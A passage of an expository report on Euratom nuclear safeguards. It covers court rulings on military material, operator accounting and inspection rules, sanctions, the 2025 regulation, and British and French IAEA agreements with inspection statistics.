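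Geelhoed's argument on safeguards was stronger than the Court's. An exception for some military material makes little sense in a treaty that does not apply to military material at all. Article 24 is also hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning, because it sets up a secrecy system for Community research results whose disclosure could harm a member's defence. The comparison with the Economic Community treaty is more persuasive for the health chapter, which has no military exception and which, if fully applied, would have opened the records of every weapons site. The drafting history does not settle the point, since the French disagreed among themselves about whether the treaty should mention military work, and the final text includes a military exception in one chapter but does not mention the subject in others.

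The second case, C-65/04, concerned a risk to more people. The nuclear submarine HMS Tireless docked at Gibraltar in May 2000 with a cracked pipe in its reactor's cooling circuit and stayed for a year. The navy had not classified the port as suitable for nuclear repairs, and upgraded its classification after the submarine docked. British rules required a ten-kilometre protection zone for a port with the new classification. Most of the people within that distance lived in Spain, where Verdú Baeza says they had no emergency plan or information.

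Environmental groups on both sides of the border complained to the Commission. Britain said that Gibraltar had a public safety plan, available in the public library, but Verdú Baeza looked for a copy and could not find one in any library open to the public. In February 2004 the Commission sued under a 1989 directive that requires governments to tell people in advance what to do in a radiation emergency.

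Geelhoed was again the Advocate General, and he tried to distinguish this case from Jason. Detailed waste data might let a foreign expert work out how a military reactor was built, but a leaflet about emergencies would reveal no secrets. Britain could have complied by posting the safety plan to residents. Even so, he advised the judges to reject the claim because he thought the Court had deliberately chosen a categorical exclusion a few months earlier. Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine* (2005) recorded his unhappiness with the result.

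The Court agreed with him in March 2006. Nobody disputed that the reactor was military, and the judges considered no other fact relevant. They said that none of the treaty's provisions cover military uses of nuclear energy, and that a directive cannot apply more widely than the treaty article it is based on. They stressed that protecting health from military radiation was still vital, and suggested that the Community might act under its other founding treaty. Nuclear Engineering International had called a similar passage in the Jason judgment a "chink of light" for the Commission, but one that would need the support of member states' ministers.

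The Court's reasoning applies to safeguards inspectors, although neither case involved them, because the Court spoke of the whole treaty. If the Commission now claimed the right to count weapons plutonium before its special processing began, the text of Article 84 would support the claim, but the two judgments would count against it.

### What the Community owns

On the civil side, the Court has read the Community's powers broadly. The Community owns plutonium and enriched uranium, which Article 86 calls special fissile material, but this ownership is largely nominal because Article 87 leaves the holders free to use it. The ownership covers only material subject to safeguards, so France's weapons plutonium belongs to France.

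The Community's ownership, nominal or not, had legal consequences. When the IAEA drafted a convention in the 1970s on protecting nuclear material from theft, the Court had to decide whether the member states, the Community or both had the power to join (Court of Justice of the European Communities, *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection*, 1978). In Ruling 1/78 of 14 November 1978, it reasoned that any loss or misuse of the Community's property was the Community's concern, and that safeguards were no longer a matter of national sovereignty. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told Parliament that the Community would have to be associated with its members in accepting the convention (Hansard, 1979). After extensive bargaining, the negotiators reached a compromise that opened the convention to regional organisations such as the Community (European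 Commission, *COM(1979)727*, 1979).

A British MP asked whether the ruling changed the ownership of fissile material in Britain or the defence of its nuclear sites (Hansard, 1978). A Foreign Office minister, answering a question about the NPT, pointed out that the convention dealt with material for peaceful purposes (Hansard, 1978). Even at its broadest, then, the ruling did not give the Community a say over the weapons programme.

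### Who decides what is for defence

Under the two lines of case law, the Community has strong powers over civil material and none over military material, so it matters a great deal which material counts as military. Article 84 does not specify who decides this, but in practice the state does. Article 39 of the 2025 regulation exempts material, plants and parts of plants that a nuclear-weapon state has assigned to defence. This exemption is wider than the one in Article 84 because it covers plants as well as material, and because it starts with the state's decision, even if no special processing has begun.

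A dispute over the Devonport naval dockyard shows why it matters more since the Jason judgment whether an activity is military. Britain had authorised a company that refitted submarines there to dispose of radioactive waste, and the Commission objected that it had not received the data it was due. Britain replied that the project was military (Agence Europe, 2003). The Commission did not need to dispute this. Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice* reports its spokesman's answer that the health chapter covered both military and civilian waste. Since the judgment in 2005, the Commission can no longer give that answer. To act, it must show that the activity is not military, and the Court has given it no test for a private company that works for the navy or a plant with both military and civilian customers.

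A government's promises to foreign suppliers limit what it can classify as military, as does Article 192, which forbids members to take measures that could jeopardise the treaty's objectives. The Commission could in principle ask the Court to find that a state had classified civil work as military in bad faith, but it would struggle to prove this because the best evidence would be inside a site that its inspectors could not enter.

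Falsely labelling civil nuclear activity as military would be less alarming in France than in a country without nuclear weapons, because it would not create a new nuclear-weapon state. It could still harm neighbours by hiding commercial technology, as West Germany feared in 1956, or by leaving people without information about a radiation risk, as around Gibraltar.

The Court's approach also restores, in one respect, the formal equality between member states that existed in 1957. The NPT's ban on nuclear weapons does not cover submarine reactors. If a member state without nuclear weapons built nuclear submarines, the Commission's regulations, which reserve the exemption for nuclear-weapon states, would keep the submarines' fuel under Euratom safeguards. The government could argue that the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military uses in any member state, including submarines, and that a regulation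 cannot go further than the treaty. Under the reasoning in the Tireless case, it would have a good chance of winning.

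## How Euratom inspects civil material and punishes breaches

Every company, laboratory or university that holds civil nuclear material in the European Union must account for it to the Commission in grams, and for a large plant this duty begins before construction.

### Declaring the plant

Article 78 of the Euratom Treaty obliges anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear plant to declare its "basic technical characteristics", as far as safeguards require them. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, the future operator of a reactor, fuel factory or other large plant sends a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options. The operator must give the plant's owner, location, purpose and capacity no later than its first application for a construction licence. The complete declaration is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Inspectors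 have six months to send initial comments, so an operator that declares at the deadline may receive them only two or three weeks before the material arrives.

The questionnaire for reactors has 59 items. Some cover basic engineering details, such as the power, the coolant and the number of fuel assemblies. Others cover the ways fuel could leave. The operator has to describe the fences and access routes, the openings in the reactor vessel, the path fuel takes through the building, and the radiation one metre from a spent assembly. The radiation level matters because intensely radioactive fuel can leave only in a heavy shielded cask, which is hard to move past a camera unnoticed. The operator also has to show where inspectors could fit seals, cameras and lasers.

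An operator must tell the Commission at least 20 days before it starts altering a plant's layout, especially the routes to places where it uses or stores nuclear material. A new door in a plutonium store would need this notice. The operator can report most other changes, such as a new turbine, up to 30 days after finishing them.

The Commission must also approve the chemical technique a reprocessing plant uses. Mildenstein notes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin that the IAEA has no comparable power over operators.

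After consulting the operator and the government, the Commission then sets rules for the individual plant in a decision addressed to the operator. These rules specify where the operator takes measurements, how often it counts its stock, which samples it takes for the inspectors, and which equipment is essential to the plant. If the Commission asks for special services, it reimburses their cost, but the operator may not make a profit.

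### Keeping the books

The rules also set the boundaries of the plant's accounting areas, called material balance areas. A fuel factory might have one area for incoming powder, another for the production hall and a third for finished fuel. Smaller areas make it easier to find where a loss occurred, but they require more measurements, each with its own error.

The operator sends the Commission an inventory change report for each area within 15 days of the end of each month, even if nothing has moved. It keeps separate accounts for depleted uranium, natural uranium, uranium enriched to less than 20%, uranium enriched to 20% or more, plutonium and thorium. Because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a fuel rod, a reactor's operator calculates how much uranium the reactor has consumed and how much plutonium it has made, and reports the result by the time the fuel leaves the reactor area.

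When a batch of material moves from one area to another, the sender states a quantity and the receiver measures it again. A large difference between the two figures may mean that an instrument is faulty or that material was lost on the way. Carriers must sign for the material they accept and hand over. Brokers who never handle the material must keep records of their deals for five years after the contract ends.

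The accounts also show which material came with conditions from a foreign supplier. Each supplier's conditions have a code that follows the material through the plant, in proportion to its share of any mixture. If an operator mixes 30 kg of uranium under Canadian conditions with 70 kg under none, the Canadian conditions apply to 30% of the product, waste and losses. The conditions therefore apply to a quantity in the accounts rather than to particular atoms, and an operator may swap codes between two equivalent quantities with the Commission's permission.

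An operator must write to the Commission without delay, rather than wait for the monthly report, if it thinks it has lost or gained material in an unusual incident, if a shipment is missing or very late, or if a barrier has unexpectedly changed so that someone could remove material without authority.

The operator takes a physical inventory once every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the previous one. It sends the Commission its programme for the inventory at least 40 days ahead so that inspectors can attend. Staff count the items, weigh and analyse the loose material, and list every batch. Within 30 days, the operator sends the Commission this list and a balance report. The report starts from the previous inventory, adds the increases, subtracts the decreases and compares the result with what staff found.

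### Counting by effective kilograms

A gram of depleted uranium and a gram of plutonium take up the same space in the accounts, but only one of them is of much use for a bomb. The regulation therefore also measures material in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment × enrichment

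The enrichment is written as a fraction, so a delivery of 1,000 kg of reactor fuel at 4% counts as 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.04, or 1.6 effective kilograms. A delivery of 100 kg at 90% counts as 100 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 81. The smaller delivery contains a little over twice as much uranium-235 (90 kg against 40 kg) but counts for about 50 times as much. Multiplying by the enrichment once gives the weight of uranium-235. Multiplying again reduces that figure more for less enriched uranium, which is further from weapons grade.

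| Material | Multiply the weight by | Amount equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 0.81 | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 0.04 | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 0.0016 | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 0.0001 | 10,000 kg |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or less) and thorium | 0.00005 | 20,000 kg |

How closely a holder is supervised depends on how many effective kilograms it has. Places that use or store more than one effective kilogram come under the full set of plant rules, while those with less can have shorter ones. An operator must also give advance notice before exporting more than one effective kilogram from the Community, in one consignment or over twelve months. The same applies to shipments in either direction between France, the only member state with nuclear weapons, and any other member state, but not to shipments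 between two other member states, such as Germany and the Netherlands.

### When 1.5 kg is missing

Suppose a factory making plutonium fuel found 500 kg of plutonium at its last inventory. Since then it has received 810 kg and shipped 800 kg, so the books show 510 kg. Staff now measure all the plutonium on site and find 508.5 kg. The material unaccounted for is 1.5 kg, less than a fifth of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

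Whether measurement error could explain the gap depends on the kind of error. If the 800 kg left in 100 batches of 8 kg, an error of about 1% in each measurement would be 0.08 kg. Random errors, some too high and others too low, mostly cancel, so the typical error in the total would be 0.08 kg multiplied by the square root of 100, or 0.8 kg. If the instrument reads 1% too high every time, the errors add up to 8 kg. A badly calibrated instrument could hide the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium, or make it look as if a factory had lost that much when it had not. This is why the regulation requires operators to keep estimates of both random and systematic errors.

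If good calibration brings the combined error down to 0.3% of the 800 kg of throughput, the standard error is 2.4 kg, which is the typical size of the gap in a factory where nobody takes anything. If the errors are normally distributed, such a factory would show a shortfall of 1.5 kg or more at about one inventory in four. To keep false alarms to at most one inventory in twenty, an inspector would suspect a loss only when the shortfall reached just under 4 kg.

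If somebody stole 8 kg at once, the gap would exceed the 4 kg threshold about 95% of the time. But in a factory with ten times the throughput and the same percentage error, the standard error would be 24 kg and the threshold about 39 kg. An annual inventory would reveal the same theft less than 10% of the time. More precise measurements make theft easier to detect, and so do more frequent inventories, because less material passes through the factory between them.

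Slow theft is harder to find. Suppose somebody takes 1.5 kg every year from the smaller factory. If each year's error is independent of the last, the total stolen grows faster than the combined error, so adding up the yearly gaps eventually exposes the theft. With these figures that takes seven years, by which time 10.5 kg is gone. If the error comes from the same biased instrument each year, the theft may never stand out.

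A gap of 1.5 kg can therefore occur in honest work, but it does not prove that the work was honest. The operator must test its balance against justified uncertainties in measurement and processing, and record how it investigated any discrepancy. It might clean out a filter where powder has collected, or recalibrate a scale. A surplus should also be explained, because an operator that has secretly built up extra material could remove it later without leaving a gap.

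### Seals, cameras and visits

Inspectors use seals and cameras because accounting alone leaves doubt. Once they have measured a container's contents and sealed it, they don't need to measure them again at the next visit if the seal is intact. A camera over a spent fuel pond can show whether anyone has brought in a cask since the last visit. These methods work well in power stations, where the fuel consists of large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Measurements matter more in factories that handle powder or liquid, because somebody could remove a little material without removing any object recognisable on camera.

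Inspectors also need their own instruments and laboratories, since an operator's scales could be faulty or deliberately altered. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, provides them. According to *Joint Research Centre's Support to Nuclear Compliance Assurance*, the Centre's work for 2023 and 2024 included developing tools for inspectors, running an on-site laboratory and analysing data. It also supplied reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their instruments.

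The Commission can monitor unused plutonium and enriched uranium more simply. Under Article 80 of the treaty, it may require the owner to put any surplus in a store that the Commission can supervise, though the owner can have the material back on request.

The Commission tells operators about most inspections in advance so that they can adjust their work. Mildenstein explains that in many plants, including power reactors, diverting material is technically difficult anyway. Other inspections come with 48 hours' notice or less, or with none at all. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, there were 82 such inspections across the Community in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some at the request of the IAEA and together with its inspectors. Announced visits suit inventory checks, because the operator has to stop work and lay out its stock, while surprise visits are better at revealing what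 the operator does when it isn't expecting inspectors.

### The right to enter

Article 81 of the consolidated Euratom Treaty gives the Commission's inspectors access "at all times" to all places, data and people dealing with material or equipment under safeguards. The Commission must consult a country's government before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before that inspector's later ones. Inspectors must carry proof of their authority. The government may send officials with them, but those officials must not delay or obstruct the work.

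Inspectors have access only as far as safeguards require. An inspector who needs to count fuel rods may look into the store but has no general right to read a company's commercial plans. This limit also helps protect industrial secrets, a matter that had worried West Germany in 1956. The regulation separately requires the Commission to make every effort to keep those secrets confidential.

If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission must apply to the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can order the inspection itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The Commission has no police, so in either case the national authorities must then make sure that the inspectors get in.

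Three days is very quick for a court, but it can be enough time to move a container. It is shorter than the one to three weeks the IAEA estimates it would take to turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb parts. An operator who refused entry would also draw attention to the site, and would still have to explain any gap in the accounts when the inspectors came in.

### Orders to governments

Inspectors report any infringement to the Commission. Under Article 82, the Commission can then issue a directive requiring the government to end the infringement by a set date. If the government misses the date, the Commission or any member state concerned can take the case directly to the Court. In ordinary EU cases, the Commission must first give the government a chance to reply in a preliminary procedure. Södersten, whom Mildenstein cites, takes the absence of this step as a sign that the treaty's founders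 considered safeguards urgent.

In 2004 the Commission used this power against Britain over B30, an old spent-fuel pond at Sellafield, the reprocessing site in north-west England. High radiation and cloudy water prevented inspectors from properly checking the fuel and debris in the pond. The Commission ordered Britain to draw up a plan to fix this.

At the pond, inspectors had a right to enter but could not verify material they could not see clearly or approach. Secrecy had little to do with this limit. A court could have ordered Britain to act sooner, but someone would still have had to recover the fuel and sludge with remote equipment. The 2025 regulation's rules on early design are partly meant to prevent more plants from being built that inspectors cannot check.

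### Sanctions on operators

The Commission can also punish an operator directly. Article 83 lists four sanctions in order of severity:

- a warning;
- withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the government choose together;
- withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

Euratom's sanctions do not include fines. The lightest mainly harms an operator's reputation, while the heaviest could close its plant. An appeal to the Court suspends a sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement, so an operator can gain time by appealing.

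The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin lists eight cases in which the Commission has imposed a sanction.

| Year | Operator | Country | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | ANF | West Germany | Administration |
| 1992 | UKAEA, Dounreay | Britain | Warning |
| 1994 | Escuela Técnica Superior | Spain | Warning |
| 1994 | ATUE, Cadarache | France | Warning, unpublished |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten | Britain | Warning |
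| 1997 | Enusa, Juzbado | Spain | Warning |
| 2005 | UKAEA, Harwell | Britain | Warning, unpublished |
| 2006 | BNG, Sellafield | Britain | Warning |

Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany, sent enriched uranium to the United States by mistake in 1990. On 1 August that year, the Commission decided to place the company under administration, a sanction it has imposed on no other operator. ANF challenged the decision in the Court of Justice and lost in January 1993. The Court held that the Commission can punish an infringement even after it has ended. Otherwise, an operator could escape punishment by correcting its books as soon as inspectors found the error, and the Commission could hardly ever punish an export, which is over once the material has arrived.

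The treaty requires operators to declare their plants, keep proper accounts and admit inspectors. The Commission can punish a breach of any of these duties without showing that someone meant to make a weapon, so a sanction is not evidence of a secret weapons programme. It was able to impose the second most severe sanction on its list on ANF without needing to suspect ANF of helping to build a bomb.

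Five of the eight sanctions fell on operators in Britain or France, and four of those five fell on state-owned operators. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) was a public body, and BNG Sellafield was part of the government-owned British Nuclear Fuels. ATUE was a uranium workshop of the CEA, the French agency that also designs the country's nuclear warheads. Euratom's inspectors could find fault with the CEA's civil work, although they were not allowed to see its military work.

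The Commission warned Sellafield on 15 February 2006 and published the warning in the EU's Official Journal that September. It never published its warnings to Cadarache and Harwell. An operator that receives a warning pays nothing and loses no material, so most of the warning's force comes from publicity. If the warning is unpublished, a state-owned operator mainly has to worry about what the Commission might do next time.

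The Spanish technical school and the British tungsten company on the list show that the rules also apply to holders outside the nuclear industry. Smaller operators may be more likely to break them, because a school, unlike a power company, probably doesn't employ specialists in nuclear accounting.

The bulletin lists no sanctions after 2006. Operators may have become more careful, or the Commission may prefer to settle problems without a formal decision. Formal punishment is rare, with eight cases in more than six decades, so in practice the system depends on operators correcting their mistakes when inspectors point them out.

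### What changed in 2025

The Commission has issued safeguards regulations since 1959. Before replacing the 2005 version, it evaluated how well those rules had worked, with contributions from 85 operators and 23 national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), the rules had worked but were becoming less effective, mainly because the industry and its technology had changed. The Commission held no public consultation, partly because information about safeguards is sensitive.

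Most of the bookkeeping stayed the same. Operators still report changes every month, take an inventory every year and count in grams. The new regulation changes when they must involve the Commission, how they send information, and how much those who hold very little material must do.

The early declarations for new plants are one such change. The Commission calls this approach "safeguards by design" and also applies it to major alterations and to the dismantling of old plants. Adding a camera mount to a drawing costs much less than cutting one into a finished concrete wall in a radioactive area. Operators dismantling a plant now update its description every month in which the details change, until nobody could use what remains to process nuclear material.

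The rules also cover sites for the final disposal of spent fuel and waste. The European Commission (2025) provided new questionnaires for deep underground repositories, plants that seal spent fuel into containers for burial, and new types of reactor. Nobody can take a physical inventory of fuel under hundreds of metres of rock, so inspectors have to establish what is in each container before it is buried and then monitor the routes out of the repository.

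Reports and declarations must now be electronic. Inspectors can ask a large plant for an up-to-date electronic list of every item in stock and, if they give reasons, for copies of its operating records. Operators must also keep the results of quality checks on their own accounting. An electronic list is easier to compare with the previous month's reports than paper records are, but its accuracy still depends on the plant's measurements.

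Small holders of nuclear material have lighter reporting duties. A national authority can combine many of them into a single reporting unit if together they hold no more than one effective kilogram. Holders of certain small or harmless quantities can ask to report yearly instead of monthly. This leaves inspectors more time for plutonium and high enriched uranium, where errors matter most.

The Commission's draft extended the rules to certain items other than nuclear material that foreign suppliers provide under conditions, but the final regulation leaves them out. The regulation took effect in July 2025, and the new plant questionnaires became compulsory that December. Operators continue to report monthly stock changes and yearly inventories in the old formats until the new ones apply on 16 October 2028.

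### Plants that nobody has declared

These checks all start from a declaration, so the accounts would still balance if somebody built a small undeclared enrichment plant and fed it uranium that had never entered them.

The treaty allows inspectors to visit an undeclared plant. Its operator would be breaking Article 78, and the right of access in Article 81 covers installations subject to safeguards, whether or not anyone has declared them. But inspectors would have difficulty knowing where to look, because Euratom does not routinely take environmental samples. Mildenstein's source on sampling is a 1997 study by Annette Schaper, so the practice may have changed.

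The European Commission's regulation requires a yearly description of each nuclear site in most member states. The description includes buildings that contain no nuclear material but provide essential services, such as heavily shielded rooms for handling radioactive objects. Article 39 exempts France from this requirement, but inspectors there still receive technical descriptions of the civil plants.

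France may lawfully keep defence plants hidden from the Commission, so inspectors there have less reason to search for hidden plants than to check that no civil material has entered a defence plant without appearing in the accounts.

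## Why Britain accepted inspection and what the IAEA adds

Britain needed Euratom less than France did in 1957. It had tested a bomb five years earlier and enriched its own uranium, so a joint enrichment plant would have meant sharing technology it already had. It was also trying to revive its wartime nuclear partnership with the United States, which had objected two years before to British help for a French enrichment plant. Ministers had reason to fear that pooling knowledge with the Six would prevent Britain from regaining access to American secrets, which it did under a defence agreement in 1958. They were also wary of a European authority with power over British industry.

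Inspection was probably a smaller obstacle. The defence exemption would have protected Britain's weapons plants, although its first power reactors, which also made plutonium for bombs, would have been hard to classify. In 1959 Britain settled for an agreement to cooperate with Euratom from outside.

### The price of joining Europe

Britain later changed its mind about joining the European Communities, and membership included Euratom. President de Gaulle of France vetoed British membership in 1963 and again in November 1967. Edward Heath's government took Britain in on 1 January 1973. From that month, Euratom safeguards applied to every civil nuclear installation in the country, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1983). A new member had to accept the existing Euratom Treaty, including its inspections and the exemption that France had obtained.

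Safeguards had worried British ministers for years before that, mainly for diplomatic reasons. Historian Malcolm Craig's *The United Kingdom, an Integrating Europe, and the NPT Negotiations* describes government papers from 1966 to 1968, when the NPT was under negotiation. British diplomats reported that all six Euratom capitals feared for the Community's future because the IAEA might absorb its powers. The Six also feared that inspectors from nuclear-weapon states would spy on companies in states without nuclear weapons. Britain wanted the treaty, but it also wanted the Six to admit it to the Communities.

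In March 1967 Prime Minister Harold Wilson told colleagues that Britain should discuss the matter as a European power and not fight American battles. Two months later his foreign secretary, George Brown, warned of a possible confrontation over Euratom safeguards, with the Americans and Russians on one side and Euratom's members on the other. He said the success of Britain's whole European policy might then depend on which side it chose. Even after the second veto, Brown told a cabinet committee that the quarrel over the treaty's safeguards article was particularly awkward for Britain because it hoped to join Euratom. None of the papers Craig summarises treats outside inspection of British plants as valuable in itself.

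By 1967 Britain had put one civil plant under IAEA safeguards, though no treaty required it to. This was the nearest it came to choosing inspection freely. A minister presented it in Parliament as a British initiative towards international verification. It was a small commitment that gave the government an example to point to. Britain seems to have accepted inspectors in order to join the Communities or to persuade other countries to accept them too, rather than because it thought its own material needed watching.

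### The offers of 1967

The draft NPT required inspection only in states without nuclear weapons. West Germany and others objected that this would handicap their companies, which would have to stop work for inventories and show their processes to foreigners while American and British competitors did neither. This complaint was separate from the one about which states could have nuclear weapons, because a West German company could lose a contract to a British one even if neither country diverted any nuclear material.

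On 4 December 1967 Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, announced that Britain would offer to accept safeguards similar to those under the treaty once these were in force in the non-nuclear-weapon states, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" (Hansard, 1967). President Lyndon Johnson had just made a similar offer for the United States. One MP, who said Johnson had named about 80 American reactors, asked which British plants would be open to inspection. Mulley replied that this would have to wait. He also thought France was unlikely to follow.

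When the House of Lords discussed the statement the same afternoon, Lord Carrington, a Conservative, objected that the government wanted to put nuclear and non-nuclear powers on the same footing but had excluded the only activity that anyone would want to keep from inspectors. "In practice you are not doing very much," he told the minister, Lord Shackleton, according to Hansard (1967). Lord Ogmore asked how inspectors could do their work if a government could declare any inspection to be against the national interest.

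Shackleton conceded that the offer gave no protection against a nuclear power making weapons. He thought the real burdens of inspection were its expense and the risk of revealing commercial information, and Britain was willing to bear them as well. It could still reject individual inspectors, such as one from the Soviet Union.

Carrington was right about weapons, and the ministerial answer of 1983 said that Britain's agreement was not intended to assure other governments that civil material would stay out of the defence programme. But his objection does not refute the commercial argument, because a British fuel factory that has to stop for an inventory loses as much time as a German one, whatever happens at a nearby weapons plant. The offer met the German complaint to the extent that inspectors came.

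It is harder to show that the offers brought West Germany into the NPT. *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019) reports that Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty but said they would ratify it only after a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. The agreement they got in April 1973 let the IAEA verify Euratom's findings instead of replacing Euratom's inspectors, and the five ratified the NPT two years later. Their stated condition therefore concerned Euratom's survival more than equal treatment with Britain. The offers may have made it easier for them to sign.

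### Two agreements

Britain turned its offer into a three-party agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, signed in September 1976. When it took effect on 14 August 1978, it was the first of its kind for any nuclear-weapon state. The IAEA published the text as INFCIRC/263, *Accord en date du 6 septembre 1976 entre le Royaume-Uni de Grande-Bretagne* (1978). The preamble repeats Britain's 1967 argument that it wanted to show other states that safeguards would not harm their commercial interests.

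France, which did not join the NPT until 1992, had made no such offer. But in July 1977 it told the European Commission it was willing in principle to negotiate, if the agreement took account of its position as a military nuclear power. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)519* (1977) mentions this without giving France's reasons, but the French government set them out three years later when it asked parliament to approve the agreement.

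The French government explained in the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre la France* (1980) that some exporting countries demanded checks on peaceful use from all their customers as a matter of principle, including those with nuclear weapons. Earlier contracts had left the checking to Euratom, but some recent ones gave it to the IAEA, and France had no general legal arrangement for IAEA inspectors to work on its territory. The government stressed that France alone would decide whether to import anything on such terms. France could still use material without a peaceful-use commitment for any purpose, including weapons.

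France thus had a reason, as a buyer, to admit the IAEA, much as it had accepted conditions on American uranium in the 1950s. It signed its agreement, INFCIRC/290, in July 1978, and this took effect in September 1981. The table compares the British text with the French one, published in the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981).

| | Britain (INFCIRC/263) | France (INFCIRC/290) |
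|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Show that safeguards bring no commercial disadvantage | Encourage more states to accept safeguards |
| Material covered | All material in British plants, except where national security requires exclusion | Material that France designates |
| Removing a plant from the list | At any time, for national security reasons | At any time, with no reason required |
| Withdrawing material | After notice, for national security reasons | After notice, with no reason required |
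| Who chooses plants to inspect | The IAEA, from Britain's list | The IAEA, from France's list |
| Who reports to the IAEA | The Commission | The Commission |

On paper, Britain includes everything except what national security requires it to remove, while France includes only what it chooses. The difference has been large in practice, even though neither agreement gives anyone else the power to decide what British national security requires. In 2019 Britain's list had 61 plants and France's had 17, although the French nuclear industry was much bigger. France had 19 nuclear power stations at the time, so its list could not have covered even those. The civil plants left off France's list remain under Euratom safeguards.

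France is not entirely free to choose what it places under IAEA safeguards, however. Its agreement suspends older IAEA safeguards agreements that applied in France, on condition that the material under the new one is always at least equivalent in quantity and composition to what the older ones would have covered. If an older agreement covered 100 tonnes of natural uranium, France must keep an equivalent 100 tonnes under IAEA safeguards, though not necessarily the original uranium. This condition protects suppliers better than the words "material that France designates" suggest. The agreement also provides for talks on applying the same arrangement to other supply commitments.

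### Sharing the work

The IAEA depends on the Commission for most of its information. The Commission passes on accounting reports and plant descriptions for the listed French plants, including those the IAEA has not chosen to inspect. The same arrangement applied in Britain, so IAEA staff in Vienna could study the accounts of all 61 British plants and choose a different plant to visit if something looked odd.

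Where both inspectorates work in the same plant, the IAEA must reach its own conclusions without repeating everything Euratom does. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" Supplementing the Agreement* (1979) contains the working rules for Britain. In enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and places with significant quantities of plutonium, the two bodies' inspectors formed a joint team. They shared worksheets, used a single agreed seal where possible and made identical copies of the data for both organisations. Each organisation could still analyse its own samples. Requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector.

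The negotiators expected this to take a lot of inspectors' time. For a model factory turning 300 kg of plutonium a year into fuel, they allowed 530 days for Euratom inspectors and 500 for the IAEA's. A plant reprocessing enough fast-reactor fuel to yield 1,000 kg of plutonium a year would need 670 and 630 days respectively. In 1992 the two organisations agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", which reduced the effort by giving each task to one person wherever possible.

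The French agreement also sets a legal maximum. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the formula is:

maximum inspector-days a year = 30 × √E

The legal limit for a plant handling plutonium is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. A reprocessing plant that separates 10,000 kg of plutonium a year could therefore receive up to 3,000 inspector-days a year. The IAEA used 110 in the whole of France in 2019, so the legal limit cannot explain why the number is so low.

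### Eleven plants out of 400

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it makes in nuclear-weapon states, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website from Hiroshima Prefecture. The figures are in the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a restricted document that later appeared on a law blog.

| State | Plants offered | Plants chosen | Plants inspected | Inspections | Inspector-days |
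|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 61 | 3 | 3 | 43 | 200 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 3 | 23 | 110 |
| China | 26 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 67 |
| United States | 273 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Russia | 23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 400 | 11 | 10 | 79 | 392 |

In the same year the agency carried out 432 inspections in Iran alone, using 1,103 inspector-days. Its budget is limited, and it learns more from visiting a country that has promised not to build a bomb. The preamble to the French agreement also calls for the agency to spend no more than the agreement's limited purpose requires. The agency is not obliged to inspect the plants on the list. In the United States it has inspected about 20 plants since 1980 from a list of close to 300, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a guide from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC.

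The agency has chosen the few plants it inspects with some care. In France they are an enrichment plant, a reprocessing plant and a fuel factory. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017), they were the enrichment plant at Capenhurst and stores at Sellafield for plutonium from reprocessing. The 2019 report's breakdown of inspections by type of plant implies that 21 of the 23 French inspections took place at the enrichment plant. Of the British inspections, 22 were at Capenhurst and 21 at the plutonium stores.

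These plants are few but hold a lot of material. At the end of 2019, the material under IAEA safeguards in the five states included 10,941 significant quantities of unirradiated plutonium, or about 87.5 tonnes at 8 kg each. A state with the right plants could turn any of it into bomb parts within weeks.

Even so, Euratom does nearly all the inspecting. In France in 2017, Euratom made 326 inspections and used about 1,399 inspector-days, while the IAEA added 19 inspections and 122 days, according to French officials in *Safeguards in France* (Bonino and Oddou, 2019). France accounted for about 37% of all inspection effort in the European Union. Nearly 180 accounting areas in the country are under safeguards (Calvez, Barriere and colleagues, 2023, *Euratom and IAEA Safeguards in France*). In Britain, Euratom carried out some 220 inspections in 2014 and had people at Sellafield three weeks out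 of four.

### The additional protocols

In 1997 the IAEA approved a model for "additional protocols" to its safeguards agreements. Under such a protocol, a state gives the agency more information about its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places ("complementary access"). In a state without nuclear weapons, these powers help inspectors find undeclared plants. Britain and France, however, may lawfully have undeclared plants for defence.

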